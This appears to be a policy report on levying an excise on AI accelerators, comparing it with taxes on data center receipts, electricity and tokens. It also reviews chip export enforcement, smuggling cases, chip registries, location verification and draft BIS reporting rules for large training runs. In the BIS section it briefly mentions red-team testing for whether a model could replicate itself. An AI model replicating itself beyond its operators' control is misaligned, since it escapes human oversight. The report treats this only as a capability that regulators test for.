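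The tire tax depends on the load a tire can carry, which the manufacturer marks on its sidewall, so the price of the truck doesn't matter. A percentage tax on chips would require the importer to separate the chips' value from that of the rest of the server. Suppose a $400,000 server contains eight accelerators. If the importer values them at $30,000 each and the IRS at $35,000, a 10 percent tax would differ by $4,000 per server, or $40 million on 10,000 servers.

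The federal tax on imported chemical substances offers a way to make importers supply the information. An importer that provides enough information can calculate the tax from the taxable chemicals used to make the substance. Otherwise, the tax is 10 percent of the substance's appraised value. Under the same default, the server importer would owe $40,000, compared with $28,000 if it showed that the chips were worth $35,000 each. For ozone-depleting chemicals, the Treasury publishes a table of the amounts it presumes various imported products contain. A similar table of server models and their accelerators would be simple to use, but officials would have to revise it whenever manufacturers released a new model.

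### A chip with a price and a chip without one

Nvidia sells accelerators to other companies at invoiced prices. Under chapter 32, the taxable price excludes the excise itself and the cost of delivery but includes packing. If a manufacturer sells to a related company below the fair market price, the IRS can substitute a constructive price, which is its estimate of what manufacturers ordinarily charge. The taxable price could still be disputed when a sale bundles the chip with networking equipment, software and support, because Nvidia would pay less tax if it moved part of the price from the chip to the software. The sale may also take place abroad, and the tax would then be based on the American importer's price unless the statute said otherwise.

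Google installs TPUs in its own data centers without selling them. Existing excise law treats a manufacturer's own use of an article as a sale and bases the tax on the price at which manufacturers sell "such or similar articles" in the ordinary course of trade. That works for a fishing rod, because many companies sell similar rods. For a TPU, the IRS would have to decide whether an Nvidia GPU was similar enough. The two may match in speed but differ in software, memory and networking.

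Outside sales of TPUs would provide better evidence. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in December 2025 that Anthropic had placed $21 billion of orders for racks of Google's Ironwood TPUs. But the price of a bulk order for complete racks does not directly give the price of one chip, and may reflect other terms between the companies. Without a good comparison, the IRS would probably start from cost and add a profit. The table shows how much the tax depends on that profit, assuming Google pays its suppliers $12,000 per TPU and the excise is 10 percent. The dollar amounts are illustrative.

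| How the IRS values one TPU | Taxable value | Excise |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to suppliers only | $12,000 | $1,200 |
| Cost plus 10 percent | $13,200 | $1,320 |
| A price that gives a 50 percent gross margin | $24,000 | $2,400 |
| The price of an Nvidia chip of similar speed | $35,000 | $3,500 |
| A price that gives a 75 percent gross margin, roughly Nvidia's | $48,000 | $4,800 |

On a million TPUs, the excise would be between $1.2 billion and $4.8 billion. Google would have good reason to argue for a low value. If it won, Nvidia would have good reason to object, because Nvidia's customers would pay more tax on a comparable chip. When a company uses its own chips, the IRS would also have to decide how to spread design costs over chips the company had not yet built.

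A charge per unit of TPP can be calculated without knowing the chip's price. At 10 cents per unit, the tax on an Nvidia B200, with a TPP of 36,000, would be $3,600. Google gives Ironwood a peak speed of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which makes its TPP 36,912 and its tax $3,691. The tax on the older H200 would be $1,583. The tax stays the same if the manufacturer sells the chip at a discount, bundles it with software or keeps it.

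The statute would have to specify how to calculate TPP. A chip that performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations, has a TPP of 36,000 on the first figure and 60,000 on the second, a difference of $2,400 in tax. A rule that used the highest figure would encourage designers to limit speeds their customers seldom used. Congress would also have to revise the rate from time to time, because chips keep getting faster and the tax would become a larger share of the price if prices rose more slowly than speeds. An old chip would owe the full amount even if it had lost most of its market value.

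Even if an excise is based on TPP, the IRS has to verify how many chips a company has used. When Nvidia sells 10,000 GPUs, an auditor can compare its sales records with the buyers' purchase records. But if Google installs 10,000 of its own TPUs, the best outside evidence is probably the records of Broadcom and the companies that package and assemble them, and some of those records are abroad. Counting deliveries is still much easier than agreeing on a market price for chips that are hardly ever sold, which is a strong reason to base the excise on TPP if it is to cover custom chips.

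### What the diesel tax shows about collecting early

US diesel taxation offers some support for taxing a few companies near the start of a supply chain. Diesel for trucks is taxable, but nearly identical fuel for heating and farming is not. In the 1980s and early 1990s, dishonest distributors bought fuel tax-free as heating oil and sold it to truckers. From October 1993 the government required dye in untaxed diesel so that inspectors could detect it in a truck's tank. From January 1994 the federal tax became due when fuel left the terminal, the depot where distributors collect it, instead of further down the chain.

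Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, compared sales in each state before and after the change. Sales of taxable diesel rose by 26 percent, while sales of heating oil fell by a similar amount. The increase was larger in states with higher diesel taxes. Because trucking had not suddenly expanded, much of the increase was probably fuel that distributors had previously sold to truckers as heating oil. The 26 percent refers to taxable sales, not federal receipts. The study emphasizes the dye and doesn't show how much of the gain came from collecting the tax at the terminal.

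Kopczuk, Marion, Muehlegger and Slemrod (2016), in *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?*, come closer to isolating the effect of where a tax is collected. They studied state diesel taxes, which different states collected from retailers, distributors or the suppliers at the top of the chain. Some states moved collection from one level to another, so the economists could compare revenue and prices before and after. Revenue was higher, and more of the tax appeared in the pump price, when states collected from distributors or top suppliers instead of retailers. One would expect both results if some retailers had been evading the tax and undercutting honest ones.

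Chips share some of these features. A few large companies with long-term business in the United States are safer taxpayers than hundreds of resellers, who could import servers, sell them and disappear before an audit. But the fuel terminals were inside the country, and the equivalent point for chips is mostly in Taiwan, so a US excise on importers would be collected later in the supply chain than the diesel evidence supports. The gain from collecting earlier may also be smaller for chips, because the cloud companies that buy most accelerators are less likely to disappear to evade tax than small fuel distributors were. They are more likely to dispute the taxable value, and collecting earlier doesn't settle those disputes.

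The dye is relevant if Congress adds an end-use exemption. An H200 for an exempt laboratory is the same product as an H200 for a taxable data center, just as heating oil was the same product as truck fuel. Exempt chips would therefore need a mark that inspectors could check later, and buyers would have to keep the chips where inspectors could find them. Neither requirement would be necessary if the excise had no exemption for domestic uses.

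### What it costs to collect a dollar

Published figures suggest that collecting the excise would cost the government little relative to the revenue. The IRS spent about 34 cents for every $100 it collected in fiscal year 2023, but it does not publish a separate ratio for each excise. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, reports costs by tax. Its overall cost has been around half a penny per pound collected in recent years. It has generally spent much less per pound on fuel duty, which a few oil companies pay in large amounts, than on income tax, which involves millions of people.

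An accelerator excise looks more like fuel duty. If taxable sales were $200 billion a year, a 10 percent tax would raise $20 billion. At the IRS's average ratio of cost to revenue, collecting it would cost $68 million. A specialist office of 100 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $25 million, or 12.5 cents per $100 of revenue. At a 1 percent rate, revenue would be $2 billion and the same office would cost $1.25 per $100. The staff would do the same work at either rate, so a low ratio may reflect only a high tax rate.

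These ratios also leave out the companies' compliance costs and any tax that the agency fails to collect. The gap between the lowest and highest valuations of a million TPUs is $3.6 billion, or 144 times the annual cost of the hypothetical office. The government could lose far more in revenue than the few million dollars it saved on engineers and valuation experts. The IRS and HMRC averages show that a chip excise need not be expensive to run, but they come from taxes whose bases officials already know how to measure, so they don't show what it would cost to value custom chips or verify exempt uses.

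### Taxing the data center's receipts

The main proposals before Congress tax what happens after a company installs its chips. The most developed comes from Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027. In August the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* set out a "low single-digit rate" tax on the gross receipts of data center operators. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) announced the draft legislation, which Wyden published on October 23. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) reports that the draft left the rate undecided but proposed a higher one for data centers used by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) says Congress is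 more likely to start by removing existing tax breaks for data centers than to pass the whole package.

The tax falls on whoever runs the data center and is able to sell its services, even if another company owns the building. This avoids the question of who made or imported the chips, but it brings back the problem of own use, because a data center has no separate receipts when a company runs its AI service on its own servers. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's proposal would therefore tax the greater of actual receipts and a minimum calculated from costs. The minimum would include part of the cost of buildings and equipment, annual expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, and a profit markup that reflects returns in the technology industry.

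The white paper does not give the percentages. Suppose a data center cost $10 billion, the rules count a fifth of that each year, annual expenses are $600 million and the markup is 20 percent. The deemed minimum is:

($2.0 billion + $0.6 billion) × 1.2 = $3.12 billion

If the operator receives only $1 billion from outside customers and uses the remaining capacity itself, a 3 percent tax on actual receipts would be $30 million. The deemed minimum raises the tax to $93.6 million. The IRS would have to verify the cost of the assets, the yearly expenses and the boundary between this data center and the company's other operations. For a TPU, it would only have to check what Google paid for the chip, not what it would sell for, but it would need a markup for the whole facility.

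The minimum would apply only to certain data centers. One suggested test covers operators whose data center assets originally cost more than $25 billion. Another covers any data center that provides more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. A small operator that sells 60 percent of its capacity to one customer might not know how much that customer spends elsewhere, so it would need figures from the customer's accounts to calculate its own tax. The rules would also apply where a large company controlled a data center through loans or guarantees without owning it, so auditors would have to read financing agreements.

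The tax would also exempt the share of assets that entered service before 2024, except for the largest companies. In the white paper's example, a data center with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 gets a 20 percent reduction. An operator would therefore have to record what its equipment originally cost and when it entered service, and update the record whenever it replaced a server. The staff proposed further exclusions for internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments and small local operators that do not sell to hyperscalers. They had not decided how to tax foreign data centers that serve American customers.

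### Taxing electricity

Representative Andrea Salinas's House bill, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026), uses a simpler measurement. It would add a tax on data center electricity consumption to the Internal Revenue Code. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, the rate is 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for data centers with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity, and Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. That estimate implies taxable consumption of 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's figure for all US data centers in 2023. The industry has grown since then, so revenue could be higher.

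A data center that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours and would owe $8.76 million in electricity tax. If each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the data center could run 50,000 of them. The 10 percent chip excise on those accelerators would be $175 million, or about 20 years of the electricity tax. The chip excise is due soon after purchase, while the electricity tax requires filing returns for as long as the site operates.

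Faivre and Cen say electricity is easy to measure, because utilities already collect the figures, but much harder to divide between AI and other uses. They ask whether electricity used to produce search results counts as AI use if the results later help to train a model. Salinas's tax avoids this problem by covering all of a data center's electricity, which means it also taxes ordinary web hosting. Utility bills would not include power a data center generates on site, so the IRS would need a reliable meter there as well.

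Someone also has to decide what counts as a data center. Wyoming legislators faced this question in November, when they advanced a bill to tax data centers as industrial property. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Legislators Advance Bill To Tax Big Data Centers Like Factories* (2026) reports that they added a one-acre minimum after Senator Cale Case pointed out that the original bill could cover the server room in their own building. Representative J.R. Riggins asked whether the acre referred to the building or the site, since a company could put several smaller buildings on five acres. Case doubted that developers would redesign such large projects to avoid a 2-percentage-point difference in the assessment rate. He may be right about that tax, but a higher rate would give developers more reason to split a data center into smaller buildings.

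Senator Mark Warner's bill would deny a tax break called bonus depreciation to AI data centers, which it defines by use. The Tax Foundation, a research group, notes that a facility would count as one if its owner used it "at least 20 percent" for developing or operating AI. An auditor could measure the 20 percent by floor space, electricity, chips or hours of operation, and the results might differ. Measuring hours would also require records of which jobs ran on which machines, whereas an excise on accelerators would not.

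### Taxing tokens

Language models process text in tokens, which are pieces of words, whole words or punctuation marks. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax tokens, which it defines as discrete units of data, according to Leddy. The tax rate would depend on the official unemployment rate. Fortune (2026) reports that the tax would apply to major AI companies and that its rate would rise automatically if unemployment climbed. The number of tokens is not easy to verify, unlike the unemployment rate.

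Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, which is a surcharge on finished models' output at the point of sale, for example 10 percent of what the provider bills. Cloud companies would keep records and carry out verification for the government. They already collect information about customers' computing use, and would have to add token counts while protecting the content.

Their audit system has three stages. First, the cloud company tries to verify the number of tokens without access to the model's inner workings. If that fails, the tax authority uses a "norm" rate, based on the average number of tokens used by that type of model. An independent commission would keep the averages up to date and set different norms for different languages, since the same sentence can require more tokens in one language than another. If the norm also fails, the developer must give auditors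 enough access to the model to confirm the count. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages are unsolved problems, so auditors would currently have to start with the third, which is the most intrusive.

A provider can misreport by splitting the same text into a different number of tokens, secretly answering with a cheaper model, or generating reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. Some of this matters less if the tax is a percentage of the bill, as in the paper's example. An auditor could then compare the provider's declared revenue with its customers' invoices and bank payments, as for any sales tax. Token counts are essential when the tax is a fixed amount per token, or when one subscription price covers both AI and other services.

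The paper proposes taxing only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business buys from another would be exempt. The provider would need to know whether its customer was a business and how the customer used the service. Where a cloud company also develops the model, Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to the combined company, but the cloud records would no longer come from an independent party. Google, for example, would report the use of its own model on its own chips, much as it would report its own use of TPUs under an excise.

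Irwin and colleagues consider a tax on FLOP as an alternative and concede that it may be easier to audit, but they object to it on economic grounds. If an engineer halves the computation a model needs to write 1,000 tokens, the FLOP tax falls by half although the output is worth the same to the user. Under a charge on chips, by contrast, the owner pays the same amount for an accelerator whether it runs every hour or stands idle.

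The paper also predicts that the token tax would have significant administrative costs but argues that the revenue would greatly exceed them. It does not estimate either amount, so the comparison is a judgment about scale. The most expensive companies to tax may be those that run freely available models on their own hardware, because no cloud provider keeps records and there is no sale to a customer. For these companies, the paper recommends research on monitoring the hardware and on an international register of advanced GPUs. To tax tokens, the government would then need to know who owned the chips and where they were, as well as how many tokens they produced.

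## What export enforcement shows about keeping track of chips

To collect an excise, the IRS would need to know how many accelerators a company had received. Export officials have to know where the accelerators are now and who uses them, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Their experience is the best available evidence of how far officials can trace a chip after its first sale using customs and company records.

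### What an exporter files

A company exporting an accelerator first classifies it, partly by TPP, and checks the destination and customer. If the sale needs a license, the company applies to BIS, names the buyer and end user, and states the intended use, quantity and value. When the goods leave an American port, the exporter or its freight agent files an electronic record listing the consignee, destination country, classification, quantity, value and any license number. The record has a field for a used car's identification number, but exporters do not have to list accelerators' serial numbers.

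Many chips never pass through an American port. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a server company may send the finished machines straight to Malaysia. US export law still covers these chips because their makers use American technology. But nobody files a US export record for the shipment, so BIS has to get the information from the seller.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, in 2024 and sought Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Commerce agents visited a site with Singaporean officials the next month, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed at about the same time. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation, which was still open in mid-November 2026. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, its list of companies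 that need a license to buy American technology, until November 23, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026).

A rule that took effect on November 19 requires exporters to find out much more. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. To show that it had no such knowledge, the exporter has to obtain and keep records of how the data center checks its customers, including who owns them. A foreign data center that starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese company next year will also need permission for chips it already has.

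The same rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. BIS will therefore receive applications for many shipments it previously had to reconstruct from sellers' records. It is too early to know whether foreign data centers will give exporters accurate information about their customers.

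### What BIS checks after delivery

BIS officers visit some buyers before approving a license and others after the goods arrive. In the later visits, called post-shipment verifications, they check whether the goods are where the exporter said they would be and whether the buyer is using them as declared. BIS made more than 1,400 checks in total in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, according to findings in a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki. It processed over 45,000 license applications in 2024, or about 32 for every check.

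Checks cover a smaller share of exports to the places that matter most to the chip controls. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that officers verify less than 1 percent of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong (Commerce OIG 2026). That figure covers all goods, so the share for AI chips could be higher or lower.

A separate audit by Commerce OIG (2026) found that BIS staff did not always follow up on their checks. Inspectors had not submitted some of their evidence to supervisors. Staff did not always open an investigative lead after a check with an unfavorable rating, or complete enforcement action when they could not verify the goods. The audit's summary also reports weaknesses in how BIS selected high-risk shipments for checking. BIS agreed with four of the audit's six recommendations.

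Former officials describe a similar problem higher up in the Commerce Department. One told CBS News, for *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, that enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that had received Nvidia chips, but that the department's leaders did nothing about it. The former officials spoke anonymously, and the department did not answer questions about the allegations. If they are right, part of the failure was that leaders did not act on evidence BIS already had, and a better database would not have prevented that.

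### Staff and money

Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The table compares current resources with the administration's request. The figures for the whole bureau come from the House Appropriations Committee and Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, and the rest come from Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026).

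| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |
| Budget of the whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |

The House bill for 2027 matches the full $450 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate bill provides $414.2 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. If all the new enforcement money went to the 370 additional positions, each would cost about $484,000 a year, including travel, equipment and overseas posts.

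These people enforce controls on many products besides AI chips, from machine tools to software. Fewer than 200 of them are special agents, and three or four at a time were guarding the Commerce Secretary, according to RedState's account of a report in The Atlantic. The Commerce Department acknowledged the temporary assignments and cited threats against him. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in June 2025 that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, although its funding had roughly doubled since 2013.

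BIS officials point out that enforcement brings in more than it costs. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters 2026) compares a 2025 enforcement budget of $87 million with $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But the largest recent penalties that Peters and Kessler list were for chipmaking equipment and design software. These penalties are evidence that BIS can punish large companies with assets in the United States, but little can be inferred from them about whether it can find a missing server.

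### Three prosecutions

In November 2025 federal prosecutors in Florida charged a group with sending Nvidia chips to China through other countries. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* identifies the countries as Thailand and Malaysia. According to the Justice Department, 400 A100s, an older Nvidia model, reached China in two shipments. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments: ten supercomputers containing H100s, and 50 H200s. The department said the group had received about $3.9 million from China.

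A larger case in Texas became public the next month. The company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty over exporting and trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments from China.

The largest case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers through Southeast Asia. One co-founded the server maker Supermicro, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Kessler called it a "multi-billion dollar scheme" and said BIS agents had helped obtain the indictment. The charges have not yet been tested in court.

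Prosecutors say people supplied false records in all three cases. The false part was the destination or the end user, so the paperwork could still look complete, with a real seller, a real product, a price and a named customer. More detailed forms would not have exposed this unless someone checked them against independent evidence, such as bank transfers or a visit to the building.

### How many chips went missing

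The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. No official count exists, so its researchers relied on press reports and other public evidence. Epoch AI later estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips were smuggled over 2024 and 2025, according to CBS News. Those chips would have about a quarter as much computing power as the chips China bought legally or made itself in that period.

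The two estimates are roughly compatible. Two years at the CNAS median would give 280,000 chips, just below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. But the top of that range is five and a half times the bottom, and the CNAS range is even wider. If the government could match every chip to a current owner, it could count the missing ones directly.

Individual networks may account for a large share of smuggling. Senator Mike Rounds's office says in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* that published reports have identified at least eight networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. His bill, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. The IRS already pays whistleblowers in large tax cases, so a chip levy could use the same kind of program without a new administrative system.

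### A registry of chips

Export controls depend on officials' ability to verify who uses a chip after its sale, but Ansari points out that the controls give them no way to do so. The most direct remedy is a registry in which the manufacturer would enter each accelerator's serial number, model and first buyer. The seller and buyer would each report any later transfer, and the owner would report any move to another building. The entry would close when a recycler certified that it had destroyed the chip.

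The database would be small by government standards. Suppose it held 10 million accelerators, far fewer than the number of cars in American states' records. If 5 percent of them moved, changed owner or failed each year, owners would file 500,000 changes a year, or about 2,000 per working day. A cloud company could send thousands of these in one file.

However, cars are easier to police than chips because they carry plates, and a driver without a registration risks a fine on any public road. An unregistered accelerator works as well as a registered one, and it sits in a private building. To check the registry against what is in the racks, officials would need on-site inspections or some signal from the chips. They would also have to find the accelerators that companies bought before the registry began. Manufacturers can name the first buyers, but some will have resold the chips or gone out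 of business.

### Location verification

A chip can help to prove where it is by answering a message from a server at a known location. The chip signs its answer with a secret key stored in the hardware, so that the server knows which chip replied. The server measures how long the exchange took and calculates:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, and no signal can travel faster. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a request and receives a valid response four thousandths of a second later, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away, which rules out mainland China. Slow networks can make a chip appear farther away than it is, so a late response is inconclusive, and officials would have to use another server or send an inspector. Chips that are switched off or disconnected do not respond at all.

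The method works best for telling which country a chip is in. It cannot distinguish two neighboring data centers or reveal who owns the chip or what it is computing. It also depends on the key being secure. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examined the use of security features built into chips for the broader purpose of checking what countries do with their computing power. They expect such features to be possible to bypass until engineers have made substantial progress on them.

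Chip companies have disagreed about whether location checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

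Nvidia has since announced a similar requirement, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. On November 30, it said that customers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible for customers who cooperate, but it doesn't show that the software would work against an owner determined to hide a chip.

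### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it, with minimal changes, to the annual defense bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that go abroad. The definition, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), includes software, hardware and physical measures, such as periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site. Commerce could choose a written attestation or an audit instead of a location signal. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill does not compel companies to install location tracking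 or a remote off-switch, and that Commerce could accept security practices they already use. Companies would also have to report unapproved moves and changes of end user, under rules that Commerce must finalize within the same year. The department could waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness.

These choices largely determine the cost. An attestation costs little to file but repeats what the customer has already claimed. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for periodic audits instead of random ones, which could give the customer time to prepare. The concern about the wording is reasonable, though Commerce could require audits at short notice in its regulations. An August 2025 version of the bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have had the department assess how easily someone could tamper with each method and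 what it would cost to defeat it on a large scale.

The published cost estimate is very low. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 each, for a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The new employees would write the regulations, process license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Ten people could not also inspect many foreign data centers, so a system that relied on government audits would cost considerably more.

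The estimate also leaves out most of the cost to exporters. The Congressional Budget Office does not count conditions on an export license as a federal mandate, so it leaves out the cost of fitting or running a chip security mechanism. It counts only the cost to companies that do not need a license but must answer Commerce's requests for information. It expects that cost to stay below $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats a mandate as expensive. Neither figure therefore measures the cost of tracking accelerators.

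### What a tax office would have to find

An exporter that sells to a banned buyer hides where the chip is going, but it may willingly pay the full price and keep a genuine invoice. A company evading a chip levy would have to hide the import itself or understate its value. An auditor could find evidence of either by comparing the buyer's return with the seller's accounts.

The smuggling cases are therefore less worrying for a levy than they first appear. The diverted chips had sellers and first buyers, so a tax at the first sale could have covered many of them before they disappeared. Once the tax is paid, later resales don't reduce the revenue. Smuggling a taxed chip to China doesn't usually reduce it either, because a smuggler is unlikely to claim an export refund that requires proof of export.

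This advantage disappears if tax relief depends on later events. A company that claims an export refund but keeps the chips in the United States gives a false destination, much as a smuggler does. The IRS would have a somewhat easier job than BIS because it would need to prove only that the chips had not left the country. With an end-use exemption, the IRS would also have to find out who owned the chips after a resale, and it would soon want the registry that export officials lack.

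A licensing authority needs that information even if no one has ever broken an export rule. Baker and colleagues explain that the authority has to check the computing that companies declare and also establish that nobody has a hidden data center or a large collection of chips spread over many sites. A list of first buyers goes out of date because each resale or move can combine several harmless holdings into a cluster large enough for a covered training run.

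A small gap in chip records can matter more to a licensing authority than to a tax office. An H100 performs a peak of about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s to carry out 10^26 operations in 100 days. That is less than 0.2 percent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. A tax office that missed the same share of taxable chips would lose less than 0.2 percent of its revenue, but a licensing authority could miss an entire training run.

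Epoch AI's lowest figure for smuggled chips is 290,000, which would be enough for ten such runs at once if all the chips were H100s and their owners pooled them. They are probably scattered among many buyers, however. A licensing authority could reduce its work by registering only owners with more than, say, 1,000 accelerators. It would then have to watch for owners who divided their chips among several companies to keep each holding just below the limit, so it would need records of who controls each company as well as of the chips each one holds.

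## United States rules on reporting training runs and identifying cloud customers

In 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drafted two rules to collect information about large training runs from companies. One would have required American developers and the owners of large clusters to report every quarter. The other would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model. BIS had not finished either rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The drafts are still useful because they describe each filing in detail and include official estimates of the work involved. California and New York have since passed laws with the same compute threshold, though they require different information from developers.

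### Quarterly reports to BIS

BIS published its draft rule for developers in the Federal Register in September 2024 as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. An American company would have to notify BIS if it carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The executive order set a lower limit of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and BIS intended to cover those in a separate survey.

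Under the draft, a common step in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third counts as two operations, so a company that counted it as one would report half the correct total. BIS was less clear about when several stages of training make up one run. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 4 × 10^25 for later fine-tuning could argue that it had carried out two runs, both below the threshold.

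Anyone who acquired, built or came to possess a cluster would also have to report it if its theoretical peak exceeded 10^20 operations a second, without sparsity, and its machines were joined by a network faster than 300 gigabits a second. The executive order had set the network speed at 100 gigabits, according to Ansari, so the draft would cover fewer clusters. But BIS did not specify a number format for the operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones, so the limit could mean about 100,000 H100s or about 50,000. A limit in TPP would have avoided this ambiguity, because TPP adjusts for bit length.

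Companies would email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October. The April notice, for example, would list everything planned up to October 15. If a company decided on April 20 to start a two-month run on May 1, it would not have to tell BIS until July 15, after the run had ended. The draft doesn't require a company to wait for a reply before it starts training, which is the main difference between this system and a licence.

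After receiving a notice, BIS would send the company questions to answer within 30 days. The company would have 14 days to fill in an incomplete answer and 7 days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with no more large runs or new clusters to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

According to the Federal Register notice, BIS would ask about the size of the run, how the company protected the training process from attack, and who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also ask for the results of any red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. BIS was interested in whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons or find software vulnerabilities, and whether it could replicate itself. The draft would not require a company to carry out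 any tests.

All four required topics concern models. The executive order also called for the location and total computing power of each cluster, so BIS would have had to add questions about these. It could have done so without changing the draft, which allows questions on other topics.

BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, which it said were above all or virtually all models then in use. It estimated that these companies would spend 5,000 hours a year in total on the reports, but gave no dollar figure. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person, which seems plausible if a company only has to write up tests it has already done. At $157 an hour, the rate BIS used for lawyers in its draft cloud rule, the total is $785,000. BIS published no estimate for its own staff, who would have to understand the test results as well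 as log the forms.

The draft also has no inspection program. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that BIS relied on, allows officials to inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony, so BIS had the legal power to check answers but would have needed engineers to do it. If a developer rented its machines, the owner's report on the cluster would have provided a partial check, but a developer that owned its machines would have filed both reports itself.

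Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for: Establishment of Reporting Requirements* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. He asked BIS to broaden the quarterly reports and add a confidential channel for workers and a chip registry for large collections of hardware. BIS could have used the registry to compare a company's declared clusters with the chips it had bought.

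BIS described the information as extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act would have required BIS to keep the answers confidential. The 5,000 hours do not cover guarding the answers against the espionage that Sastry and colleagues warned about.

### What the revocation changed

The draft was still unfinished in November 2024, when AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, copied it under the same title. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 told agencies to review what they had done under Executive Order 14110. Ansari cites Executive Order 14179 as the source of the revocation.

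The revocation ended the instruction to collect the reports, and companies never had to file one under the draft. It left the Defense Production Act unchanged, so while that law remains in force, a later president could order similar reports and BIS could reuse much of the draft. BIS would have to re-estimate how many companies would file, because the range of zero to 15 reflected the models of 2024.

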